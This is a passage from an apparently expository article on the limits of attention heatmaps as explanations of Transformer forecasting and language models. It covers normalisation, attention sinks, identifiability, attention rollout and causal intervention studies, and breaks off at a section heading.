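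The Gini coefficient also depends on how the data is cut into tokens. If a model attends evenly to every second hour of a day, its hourly weights have a Gini coefficient of 0.50. Merging the hours into two-hour patches makes the weights equal, and the coefficient falls to 0, although the amount of attention in each two-hour period hasn't changed. The coefficient's maximum is also lower when there are few keys. It is (n − 1)/n for n keys, or 0.75 for four days.

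None of the measures of spread shows which keys get the attention. Swapping Monday's weight with Thursday's would leave the entropy, effective number and Gini coefficient of panel B unchanged. To measure location, analysts can add up the weights on a named group of keys, such as the last 24 hours or all weekend hours. This total is the group's mass, and dividing it by the group's share of the keys gives the lift. The weekend makes up 48 of the 168 hours in a week, or 29%, so a weekend mass of 0.40 would give a lift of 1.4. Analysts should choose the group before looking at the map, because almost any map has some group of cells with a high total.

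The results also depend on whether the analyst calculates these statistics before or after averaging the heads. If one head gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, each head has an effective number of 1.4, but their average map has an effective number of 2. Only the figure calculated before averaging measures how focused the individual heads are.

### Subtracting one map from another

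A difference map shows where attention rose or fell between two configurations. The subtraction has to use the weights, or shares calculated from them, not the colours. The table shows the result of subtracting panel A from panel B at different stages.

| Day | Difference in weight | After panel-maximum scaling | After min–max scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | +0.07 | −0.26 | 0 |
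| Wednesday | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0 |
| Thursday | −0.21 | −0.77 | 0 |

Panel-maximum scaling hides Monday's large gain and makes Tuesday appear to have lost attention when it gained some. After min–max scaling, the panels look identical.

*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) gives an example of normalising before subtracting, although it studies question-answering language models. Each prompt contained 18 documents, and the model needed facts from two of them. In one condition, the researchers added an instruction that named those two documents. Their heatmap shows attention with the instruction minus attention without it, in percentage points of normalised attention mass per token. Measuring mass per token stops a long document from looking important merely because it has more words.

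In the model the researchers examined, attention shifted towards the two named documents. The increase was similar across heads but strongest in the later layers. The heatmap averages 100 examples that the model answered correctly with the instruction, and the researchers prioritised those it had got wrong without the instruction. The map therefore shows how attention changed when the instruction worked, but not whether it changed in the same way when the instruction failed. A reader would need to know that before attributing the improvement to the shift.

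Difference maps have limitations even when calculated correctly. If both rows sum to one over the same keys, their differences sum to zero, so an increase at one key requires a decrease elsewhere. Equal absolute changes can also differ in relative size. Rises from 0.02 to 0.04 and from 0.40 to 0.42 are both two percentage points, but the first doubles the weight and the second increases it by 5%.

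The two maps also need the same keys. If one model uses 12-hour patches and the other uses 24-hour patches, an analyst can add up the weights by day and subtract the daily totals. If one lookback window is longer, the analyst can compare shares of attention within the overlapping period, but should also report how much attention falls outside it. A difference map has its own colour scale, and if that scale stretches to the largest difference, a change of 0.001 can look large.

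### Learned coefficients and random seeds

Some models contain a learned number that seems easier to compare than a whole map. Yi and Seo (2026), in *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, present a weather model called CLARA in which weather stations attend to one another. For each station, CLARA uses the wind to estimate where the arriving air is coming from. It then lowers the attention score of every other station according to its distance from that upwind point:

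score(j) = content score(j) − γ × distance(j)

The content score comes mainly from the query and key, and the distance is in units of 100 km. The coefficient γ depends on the lead, which is how far ahead the model is forecasting. A larger γ shifts attention towards stations near the upwind point, but γ does not necessarily measure how much the model uses upwind information.

But the effect of γ depends on the size of the content scores. Suppose γ is 1.5 and one of two stations is 100 km closer to the upwind point, which gives it an advantage of 1.5. The closer station gets 73% of the attention if the content scores favour the other station by 0.5, but only 18% if they favour it by 3.

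Yi and Seo tested the coefficient γ on artificial data in which they knew how strongly each target depended on upwind stations. The dependence varied eightfold across six leads. They trained the model three times, then changed the inputs at upwind stations to measure the effect on its forecasts. The model had learned the dependence well, but γ stayed between 1.54 and 1.72 at every lead. Its rank correlation with the true effect was only 0.14 to 0.54 in the three runs, where 1 would mean the leads were in the correct order.

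They then divided the spread of the distance term across stations by the spread of the content scores. This ratio ranked the leads much better, with correlations of 0.89 to 1.00. Six leads make a coarse ranking, but the gap between the two measures is far larger than one or two leads trading places could explain. The amount by which the distance term changed the attention weights had a correlation of −0.26 with the true effect, so a bigger visible change in a map did not mean a bigger effect on the forecast.

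The raw coefficient γ isn't always misleading. In models trained on 96 real stations in South Korea, γ fell from 1.41 at one hour to 0.05 at 48 hours, and the relative size fell from 1.25 to 0.04. The two declines are similar because the spread of the content scores changed much less, staying between 1.29 and 1.87. A reader who saw only γ couldn't tell that the spread had changed so little.

The relative size of γ and the content scores is also not enough to determine how much the distance term improves the forecast. When Yi and Seo halved or doubled both together, the ratio stayed the same, but the distance term's benefit to the six-hour forecast changed. On their error measure, the benefit was 0.0012 with both halved, 0.0077 with both unchanged and 0.0233 with both doubled. They conclude that measuring influence on the forecast requires an intervention.

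The same study shows how much the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements of training, can affect γ. In a second artificial dataset, upwind stations had no effect on the target. At the 48-hour lead, γ was below 0.004 with one seed, 3.40 with another and 24.3 with the third. The forecasts did not depend on the upwind stations in any of the three cases. If these had been three different configurations with one training run each, a reader could easily have concluded that the third relied heavily on upwind stations.

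Comparing configurations requires training each one with several random seeds. If an attention statistic varies as much between seeds of one configuration as it does between configurations, the panels don't show an effect of the configuration.

### What the figure and caption should state

Some researchers use captions to warn readers against false comparisons between panels. Neidlinger and colleagues state that the colour scales in their main attention figure are separate for each model and panel, and they point to the matched-scale version. Yi and Seo use two maps to illustrate ordinary attention and CLARA's attention, and they explain in the caption that the weights are illustrative and relative to each map's maximum.

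To let readers compare panels, a figure also has to provide:

- the layer, heads and queries, and everything the authors averaged over
- the number of keys available to each query, the data each key covers and the keys over which the softmax runs
- the formula that turns weights into colours, with its numerical limits, and whether the panels share it
- any tokens that the authors removed, and whether they renormalised afterwards
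- the uniform baseline for each panel
- the number of seeds and the variation between them.

A short caption can hold most of this information. For two versions of an imaginary load forecaster, it might read: "Both panels show attention from the final query in layer 2, averaged over 8 heads, 2,000 test windows and 5 seeds. They cover the same 336 hours of load, and the softmax runs over time only. The left panel uses 24-hour patches, which give 14 keys and a uniform baseline of 0.071. The right panel uses 12-hour patches, which give 28 keys and a baseline of 0.036. Colours show lift on a shared logarithmic scale from 0.25 to 4, with no clipping and no tokens removed. The effective number of keys, calculated for each head and window before averaging, is 9.1 on the left (8.7 to 9.6 across seeds) and 17.8 on the right (16.9 to 18.5)."

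With this caption, a reader can convert any colour back to a weight by dividing its lift by the number of keys. It also shows that the effective number of keys is about 64% of the number available in both panels, so the right-hand model spreads its attention over more patches but not over a larger part of the two weeks.

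## Why a large weight need not mean a large contribution

A heatmap leaves out the values that the weights multiply, even when its caption is complete. A token can therefore have a large weight and little effect on the forecast, or the reverse.

### The effect of removing one token

The simplest model with this property forecasts a weighted average:

ŷ = sum of α(j) × u(j)

Here α(j) is the weight of token j, and u(j) is the forecast the model would make if token j had all the attention. Suppose an analyst removes token j and renormalises the other weights. Those weights add up to 1 − α(j), and their part of the sum is ŷ − α(j)u(j), so the new forecast is:

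(ŷ − α(j)u(j)) / (1 − α(j))

Subtracting the original forecast gives the change:

change = α(j) × (ŷ − u(j)) / (1 − α(j))

The weight is only one factor in this formula, and the other is the distance between the token's own prediction and the forecast. In the example below, the forecast with all three days is 12.2.

| Day | Weight | Own prediction | Forecast without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
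| Monday | 0.6 | 12 | 12.50 | +0.30 |
| Tuesday | 0.3 | 10 | 13.14 | +0.94 |
| Wednesday | 0.1 | 20 | 11.33 | −0.87 |

Monday has the largest weight of the three days and would be the brightest cell in a heatmap, but removing it changes the forecast least, because the other two days together predict almost the same thing. Removing Wednesday, which has a sixth of Monday's weight, changes the forecast nearly three times as much.

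Multiplying each weight by its value gives a measure of contribution that depends on where the scale's zero is set. The products here are 7.2, 3 and 2, which rank the days in the same order as the weights. If the model instead predicted the difference from a usual level of 12, the values would be 0, −2 and 8, and the products would be 0, −0.6 and 0.8. Monday would then contribute nothing. The changes in the last column would stay the same, because they depend only on differences between values. This matters because many forecasting models, including PatchTST, rescale each window to a mean of zero.

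Monday's weight gives the exact effect of a change in Monday's value when all the weights stay fixed. If the value rises by 1, the forecast rises by 0.6. In a real model, however, new data for Monday would also change its key, and so the weights. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (Hankemeier and Schilling, 2026) separates these two effects for a layer that attends over time. In the three-day example, the effect through the weights is α(j) × (u(j) − ŷ) per unit of a small change in token j's score. This is −0.12 for Monday, −0.66 for Tuesday and +0.78 for Wednesday, so the forecast is most sensitive to the score of Wednesday, the day with the least attention.

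### When the attention pattern makes no difference

If every token makes the same prediction, the forecast equals that prediction whatever the weights are. More generally, a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values, so changing the attention weights can't change the forecast by more than the difference between those two values.

Smooth and periodic series often come close to this case. Suppose a model forecasts demand at 8:00 on Monday, and attending only to the same hour on each of the last four Mondays would give forecasts of 50.1, 50.3, 49.9 and 50.2 megawatts. Moving all the attention from one Monday to another would change the forecast by at most 0.4 megawatts, although the heatmap would look completely different. Neighbouring hours in a smooth series are similarly interchangeable.

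The attention pattern still matters between groups of unlike tokens. Moving weight from 8:00 to 3:00 would change the forecast considerably if demand is low at night. Two similar readings can also have different value vectors, because those vectors may include information about position or other inputs. But where the value vectors are similar, a heatmap can show large differences in weight that barely affect the forecast. This may be one reason some forecasting models perform equally well without learned attention.

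### Length, direction and cancellation

An attention layer transforms each value vector with the output projection, the learned matrix that combines the heads. A token's contribution is its weight multiplied by this transformed vector, so it has both a length and a direction.

Suppose the transformed vectors have two components, and the rest of the model uses only the first one.

| Day | Weight | Transformed value | Weighted vector | Length | Amount reaching the forecast |
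|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tuesday | 0.3 | (0, 4) | (0, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0.1 | (5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Monday has the largest weight, Tuesday has the longest weighted vector, and Wednesday adds the most to the forecast.

Contributions can also cancel. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so if one head adds 0.3 because of Monday and another subtracts 0.3, Monday has no net effect. Monday would still be bright in both heatmaps and in their average, since attention weights are never negative.

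In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) used 992 text sequences from Wikipedia to measure the lengths of the weighted, transformed vectors in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Before weighting, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths within a head was on average 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the contributions of two tokens with equal weights could differ thirteenfold.

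For ordinary words, the length had almost no correlation with the weight (−0.06). Ignoring length therefore makes the weights less precise for those words, but it doesn't consistently favour the tokens that get more attention. Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German-to-English translation model, using sentences in which people had marked the corresponding words. The weighted lengths recovered these pairs more accurately than the weights alone. This is good evidence for including the values, but length does not measure direction or cancellation, as Tuesday's row in the table shows.

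### Attention sinks

The weights were most misleading for tokens that carry little content. BERT marks the end of each passage with a separator token, which often gets a very large share of the attention. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's transformed vector tends to be short where its weight is large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so its contribution is small. Commas and full stops showed the same tendency more weakly.

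An attention sink is a token that receives a large weight but contributes little. Sinks are useful because the softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so a head cannot directly attend to nothing. If most of the weight goes to a token with a value vector near zero, the head adds almost nothing, and the residual connection carries the existing vector forward nearly unchanged. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret the separator token in BERT as such a "no-op".

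Removing a sink can change a head's output a lot even when the sink contributes little. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, while the other tokens have values that average 10. The head's output is 1. Removing the sink and renormalising the remaining weights raises the output to 10. The sink added nothing to the output, but its large weight kept the other tokens' contributions small. An experiment that removes the sink measures that effect as well as the sink's own contribution.

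There is less direct evidence about sinks in forecasting models. Hankemeier and Schilling studied a traffic forecaster and described a "diagonal" sink, in which each time step attends mostly to itself. They derived upper limits on how strongly one step can affect another. The limit on a step's effect on other steps shrinks in proportion to the length of the window, but the limit on its effect on itself does not, because the residual connection always carries the step forward. The actual effects in a trained model may be far below these limits.

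They then trained several versions on a dataset of Los Angeles traffic, with 12 past steps as input and 12 future steps to predict. The bright diagonal appeared in the version without a residual connection, while the heatmap was diffuse in the version with one. Blocking the diagonal in the version with the residual connection barely changed the mean absolute error at the twelfth step (3.997 compared with 3.989), a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Unlike BERT's separator, a time step's own data is clearly relevant to its forecast, but attention to it was probably redundant because the residual connection already supplied the same information.

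*FLUID* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2026) lists attention sinks among the common problems of continuous-time Transformers, which handle irregularly sampled series, and adds a gate to the attention calculation to prevent sinks. Sinks are therefore a plausible concern for time-series models generally, but a proposed remedy doesn't establish how common they are.

In a forecasting model's heatmap, a sink might look like a column that stays bright for every query and every forecast window. An important hour could look the same. Plotting the lengths of the weighted vectors beside the weights would help tell the two apart.

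### Different weights, same output

Even when the values are known, the output may not determine the weights. In the three-day example, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a forecast of 12.2. So do weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2:

0.1 × 12 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.2

Monday is the brightest cell in one heatmap and the darkest in the other, yet the forecast is the same.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove that different attention weights in a Transformer layer can produce the same output. They call the weights identifiable if a head's output determines them uniquely. For one query, a head attending to n tokens has n weights. If its value vectors have d components, keeping the output fixed imposes at most d conditions on those weights, and keeping their sum at one adds another. When n is greater than d + 1, the weights can therefore change in at least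 n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output.

The new weights must also be non-negative. The softmax makes every available weight positive, so a small enough change in any of those directions keeps them non-negative. The room for change can become tiny, or even disappear, when one token has nearly all the attention.

A head with 168 hourly tokens and 64-component values has at least 103 independent directions in which its weights can change without changing its output. A head with 42 patches and values of the same size has fewer tokens than value components, so its weights are identifiable if the 42 value vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Repeated patterns can break that condition. If two Mondays have identical value vectors, weight can shift between them without changing the output, however few tokens there are.

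This result applies to a single input with the values held fixed. Other sets of weights would have produced the same output, so the output alone gives no reason to prefer the model's actual set as an explanation. That set is still not random, because the queries and keys produce exactly one set.

The softmax also can't produce every alternative set of weights. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that a head computes the scores for all its queries from the same set of keys. The rank of the score matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) therefore can't exceed the number of components in a key. An alternative set of weights might satisfy all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions but require scores that the head can't compute.

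To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices for each review. The head's keys had 64 components, and every alternative required a score matrix of rank greater than 64, so the head could not have produced any of them. The researchers sampled the alternatives at random, so the experiment doesn't rule out others that the head could produce. They conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than the earlier proof suggested but can still be non-unique.

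The rank limit matters most when many queries share the same keys. It does not restrict a model with a single query, such as the load forecaster that Akamatsu and Yamanaka studied, because a matrix with one row has rank at most one. If that model's values had fewer than 23 components, a different set of 24 weights could generally produce the same output.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the remainder effective attention. In BERT, effective attention matched the original weights for sequences shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as sequences grew longer. The peak on the separator token in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention, which agrees with the small contributions Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

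Effective attention is harder to interpret than ordinary attention because it can be negative and need not sum to one. In the three-day example, the values are about 0.23, 0.19 and 0.38, which sum to 0.80. Both sets of weights above give 12.2, so they have the same effective attention, which no longer shows how the model divided its attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the result a probability distribution.

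Another option is to change the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a version with 512-component values, which kept the weights identifiable for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Its accuracy on ten text classification tasks was generally similar to or better than the standard version's, but they did not test it on forecasting.

### Mixing across layers

All these problems can occur in a single layer. In later layers, the mixing of information between positions adds another.

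Brunner and colleagues estimated the amount of mixing in BERT by measuring how sensitive each vector was to small changes in each input token. The token at the same position accounted for a median of 30.6% of this sensitivity after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share in about 30% of cases.

Even so, the sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an even share would have been about 1.7%, and the original token's 10.7% is roughly six times that. A simple linear calculation could also identify the original token from 93% of the final vectors. So despite the mixing, the vector behind a column label in a late layer still carries information about the labelled token.

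These percentages describe BERT and not forecasting models. A forecaster with only two or three layers has fewer opportunities to mix information.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout attempts to trace attention in later layers back to the original inputs. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the method. It first averages the heads in each layer, then accounts for the residual connection by mixing the attention matrix A equally with the identity matrix I, which represents each token keeping its own information:

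B = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × I

Multiplying these matrices through the layers gives the rollout:

R = B(last) × … × B(2) × B(1)

Consider a model with two layers and two tokens, Monday and Tuesday. In the second layer, Tuesday's position gives 10% of its attention to Monday. In the first layer, Monday gave itself 80% and Tuesday gave Monday 60%. After mixing with the identity matrix, these three weights on Monday become 0.05, 0.90 and 0.30. Tuesday's second-layer vector keeps 0.95 of its weight on its own position, so its rollout weight on Monday is:

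0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.33

The second layer's heatmap would show 10% on Monday, but attention rollout gives Monday 33% because the first layer had already carried most of Monday's information to Tuesday's position.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the predicted probability changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention and 0.71 with rollout. The correlation with attention in the first layer alone, where little mixing has occurred, was almost as high, at 0.69.

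Rollout's advantage over the last layer's attention was much smaller in a second test, on a compressed version of BERT trained to classify sentiment. This test compared both maps with the model's sensitivity to small input changes. The correlations were 0.09 for the last layer's attention and 0.13 for rollout, so neither map was a good guide to sensitivity.

Rollout solves only the bookkeeping part of the problem. It assumes that information moves in proportion to the attention weights, and it leaves out:

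- the value vectors and output projections, so a sink with a tiny value counts as a major source
- differences and cancellation between heads
- the feed-forward blocks
- the actual balance between attention and the residual connection, which it fixes at half each
- the final calculation that turns the token vectors into a forecast.

The last omission matters when a model predicts many future hours from the same set of vectors. Rollout then produces one map for all the hours, although the final layer may combine the vectors differently for 3:00 and 18:00. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the equivalent limitation in image classifiers, where rollout gives the same map regardless of which class scores highest.

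When a model masks attention to later positions, more queries can attend to early tokens, so rollout is biased towards them. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to before applying rollout.

Some researchers define rollout narrowly to avoid overclaiming. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to Transformers that predict a single number, and specifies that words such as "influence" refer to propagation through the rollout matrices, not to the exact evolution of the model's internal vectors. Under that definition, rollout summarizes routing across layers. Researchers still have to check, for each model, whether it also identifies the inputs that matter.

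Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested attention maps on a system that detects AI-generated product photographs. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how much the detector's score fell. On 200 edited photographs, the score fell by 0.159 more with rollout maps than with random maps, and by 0.065 more with maps of the last layer's attention than with random maps. On an earlier version of the detector, neither method had a clear advantage over random maps. The ranking of methods therefore depends on the model, even when the test is the same.

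### Returned weights that are off the computation path

All of this assumes that the heatmap shows the weights the model used, which software doesn't always guarantee. Fast attention code often avoids storing the full matrix of weights, so a program may need to calculate them separately when a user asks to see them.

Kuturin and colleagues tried a method that combines attention weights with gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each weight. The method produced a blank map for every image. They found that, in all 24 layers, the detector's image encoder calculated the weights it returned on a path parallel to the one that produced its output. Changing the returned weights could not affect the output, so there were no gradients to use.

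The two sets of weights could still be numerically identical. A heatmap of the returned weights would then be accurate, but an experiment on them would be misleading. Someone who set the returned weights to zero and saw no change in the forecast might conclude that attention was irrelevant, even though the experiment had never altered the attention in use. The blank map made this problem visible, whereas an ordinary heatmap would have looked normal.

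An analyst can check a forecasting model's returned attention weights by multiplying them by the value vectors and applying the output projection. If the result matches the attention layer's output, the weights are numerically correct for that input. To confirm that an experiment acts on the right weights, the analyst can make a large change to them inside the attention block and see whether that layer's output changes. It should, unless the values are so similar that the weights make no difference.

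## How causal influence is tested

The result of a causal test depends on what researchers change and what they hold fixed. Changing the attention on Monday can therefore give a different result from changing Monday's data, and both results can be correct.

### Five kinds of intervention

Suppose one head in a load forecaster gives Monday a weight of 0.6, Tuesday 0.3 and Wednesday 0.1. The table lists five ways to test whether these weights influence the forecast.

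| Intervention | Example | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights | Give each day a weight of 1/3 | The value vectors | Would a different pattern change the output? |
| Mask a source and renormalise | Set Monday to 0, which leaves 0.75 and 0.25 | The values and the ratio between the other weights | Does the model rely on this route from Monday when other days can take its place? |
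| Remove a head | Set the head's whole output to zero | The other heads in the layer | Does the model need what this head adds? |
| Patch activations | Insert Monday's vector from a run on another week | The input and the other vectors in that layer | Does Monday's vector carry information that the output uses? |
| Mask the input | Replace Monday's readings with an average | The other inputs and the learned parameters | Does Monday's data matter by any route? |

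In each case, the layers after the change recompute their outputs from the altered vectors.

Replacing the weights is the most direct test of a heatmap, because only the pattern changes. Researchers can spread the weights evenly, shuffle them, copy them from another step or search for a particular pattern. Masking a source is a narrower version that sets chosen weights to zero. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, renormalise the remaining weights because the layer's output would otherwise shrink towards zero, which never happens during training.

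When Monday is masked inside one head, its content can still reach the forecast through the residual connection and through any copies that earlier layers made at other positions. Masking Monday in the input blocks all of these routes, but it also changes the attention weights, so the result doesn't show whether the effect passed through attention.

Researchers usually remove a head by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of this work by Kadem and Zheng (2026), also describes models that learn during training which heads can be removed. This is faster than testing heads one by one, which takes a separate evaluation for each head, or 144 for BERT.

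In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching to study models that answer questions about images. Before answering, these models generate "latent tokens", which are vectors that don't correspond to words. To test the common assumption that these vectors store visual details, the researchers took the vectors from one question and inserted them at the same positions and layer in a run on another. If the vectors stored the details behind an answer, the model should often have switched to the first question's answer. It did so only 5% to 13% of the time across six versions of the models.

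The researchers also put each run's own vectors back in place, which should change nothing, and accuracy moved by at most 0.018. This check is worth running before any patching experiment because it can catch coding errors that would otherwise look like a causal effect.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested models that classify texts, answer questions or judge whether one sentence follows from another. The main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors.

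"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) begins by comparing attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One is the gradient with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other is the leave-one-out effect, the change in output after deleting the word. The paper compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation.

For film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out effects. Across all datasets, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. It was higher, at 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler model that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the difference, since each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text.

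Jain and Wallace found that gradients and leave-one-out effects generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. A low correlation with these measures doesn't prove that attention is the measure at fault, and Jain and Wallace do not treat either one as ground truth.

They then replaced the weights while holding the word vectors fixed. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste" and the model's output was 0.01, meaning strongly negative. A computer search found a very different set of weights, with emphasis on "was", that also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights in this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

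The search also worked on many other texts. For classification, the goal was to find the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, and these were often close to the maximum possible distance. Hospital notes about patients with diabetes were an exception, because shuffling the weights often changed those predictions considerably. This is probably because a few words in each note strongly indicate the diagnosis.

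These results show that more than one heatmap is often compatible with the same output, which agrees with the later proofs about identifiability. They don't rule out that attention had an effect, because a search for harmless changes can succeed even in a model where most changes do harm. The shuffling test is better evidence of whether attention had an effect, because it doesn't select the changes that happen to cancel out.

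Serrano and Smith, working independently, used a less demanding test of attention. They asked whether the weights rank by importance the vectors that enter the attention layer, not the original words, so mixing between words could not count against attention. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. The main model attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences, and the researchers intervened only on the sentence-level attention.

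Removing the largest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. In most of the exceptions, the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, removing either often had almost the same effect. Removing the largest weight changed the model's decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. One likely reason is that several sentences in a document can each support the same decision on their own.

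Serrano and Smith removed weights in order, from largest to smallest, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention often did better than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often needed fewer removals still. In 10 of the 16 models that mix information between words, the gradient ranking beat attention on more than half of the test documents. Attention was therefore an informative but unreliable ranking. The gradient may do better because it takes account of the vectors that the weights multiply.

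Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights. A trained model calculates its weights with parameters learned along with the rest of the network, but the search did not use those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. This gave it a lot of freedom. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep a single number unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

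Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several tests that readers could apply to other models. The simplest is to train the same model with uniform attention weights. On a news classification task, this reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They excluded the news tasks because a task that doesn't require attention is a poor test of whether attention explains anything.

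Training a model with uniform attention weights lets the rest of the network adapt to them, whereas inserting uniform weights into a finished model does not. Comparing a model trained with uniform weights to one that learns its weights shows whether the task requires learned attention. A particular trained model could still depend heavily on its learned weights, even if another model performs as well without them.

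Another test measures how much attention varies by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds. The attention weights were similar across seeds on a set of short film reviews but varied widely on hospital notes from patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less surprising.

Finally, they trained an adversarial model, with one set of parameters for all texts, to match the original predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the originals. The training succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the originals than the weights found by searching text by text. To compare the original and new weights, they used each set to guide a simple network that reads each word without its context. The table gives that network's F1 scores.

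| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, while the adversarial weights were much worse on three of them. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter. This doesn't show that the LSTM depends on that information, because the simple network is a different model.

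Most of the models in this dispute were recurrent text classifiers with one attention layer just before the output. A Transformer forecaster has more paths that bypass attention, which could make the weights matter less. But it may also predict 24 separate hours, and it is harder to change the weights while keeping all 24 predictions the same than while keeping just one the same. Readers therefore can't use the 2019 figures to estimate how often a forecasting heatmap will mislead.

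### Weights over depth in Block Attention Residuals

A study from June 2026 compares weights and causal effects more directly, in a language model with an unusual kind of attention called Block Attention Residuals. This method replaces the sum in an ordinary residual connection with a weighted average of earlier versions of the same token's vector. The weights are spread over depth, so a large weight on an "older" source means the model is using an earlier stage of its calculation, not an earlier word or hour.

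In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Aydin Javadov divided the sources into four groups: the embedding (the vector a token starts with), the current state, the most recently completed block of layers, and all older blocks. The model had 28 layers and 0.6 billion parameters. Each of 200 prompts listed two to four names paired with words. The model had to pick which of four options was the word paired with a given name, and it got 54% right.

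Javadov masked one group at a time, renormalised the remaining weights and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The table separates the weights feeding each layer's attention sublayer from those feeding its feed-forward (MLP) sublayer.

| Source | Weight, attention | Cost of masking, attention | Weight, MLP | Cost of masking, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
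| Previous block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current state | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the MLP sublayers, the current state has the largest weight, 0.603, but masking it lowers the log-probability of the right answer by only 1.25. The embedding has a weight of 0.228, and masking it lowers the log-probability by 6.38. If these are natural logarithms, masking the current state divides the probability of the right answer by about 3.5, and masking the embedding divides it by about 590. The previous block has a weight of roughly 0.09 in both kinds of sublayer, yet masking it has no detectable effect.

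Part of this mismatch may come from averaging over layers. Masking the embedding matters almost entirely in the first third of the network, where some sublayers have only two sources available. The embedding could have far more than 0.228 of the weight in those layers and much less in later ones. The weights also come from the final token of prompts that the model answered correctly, while the effects of masking were measured on all 200 prompts. A map of weights for each layer might therefore be a better guide than the averages, though it would still need testing.

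Javadov ran the same experiments on a control model whose weights come from a formula. This model had trained with ordinary residual connections, and the software that loaded it supplied weights that ignore the input. When there are S sources, the weights are:

weight(current state) = e³ / (S − 1 + e³)

weight(each earlier source) = 1 / (S − 1 + e³)

The current state gets a weight of 0.953 with two sources and 0.742 with eight. The formula predicts an average of 0.840 over the network, which matches the measured average in both kinds of sublayer. A heatmap would show a heavy weight on the current state, but that comes entirely from the loading software.

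Masking the current state in this control lowered the log-probability by 8.24, while masking any other group changed it by 0.02 or less. The largest weight was on the most important source, even though the model had learned nothing about how to set that weight. A weight can therefore have a causal effect without showing anything about how a model responds to its input.

The study is limited to one artificial task and one trained model of each kind, and both models answered only slightly more than half of the prompts correctly. Renormalising enlarges the remaining weights, so the experiments test whether the model relies on a route, not whether the source contains useful information. The previous block might hold information that other sources can also supply. The results are good evidence that average weights can rank sources wrongly, but they don't show how often this happens with attention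 over time.

### Moving attention and removing heads

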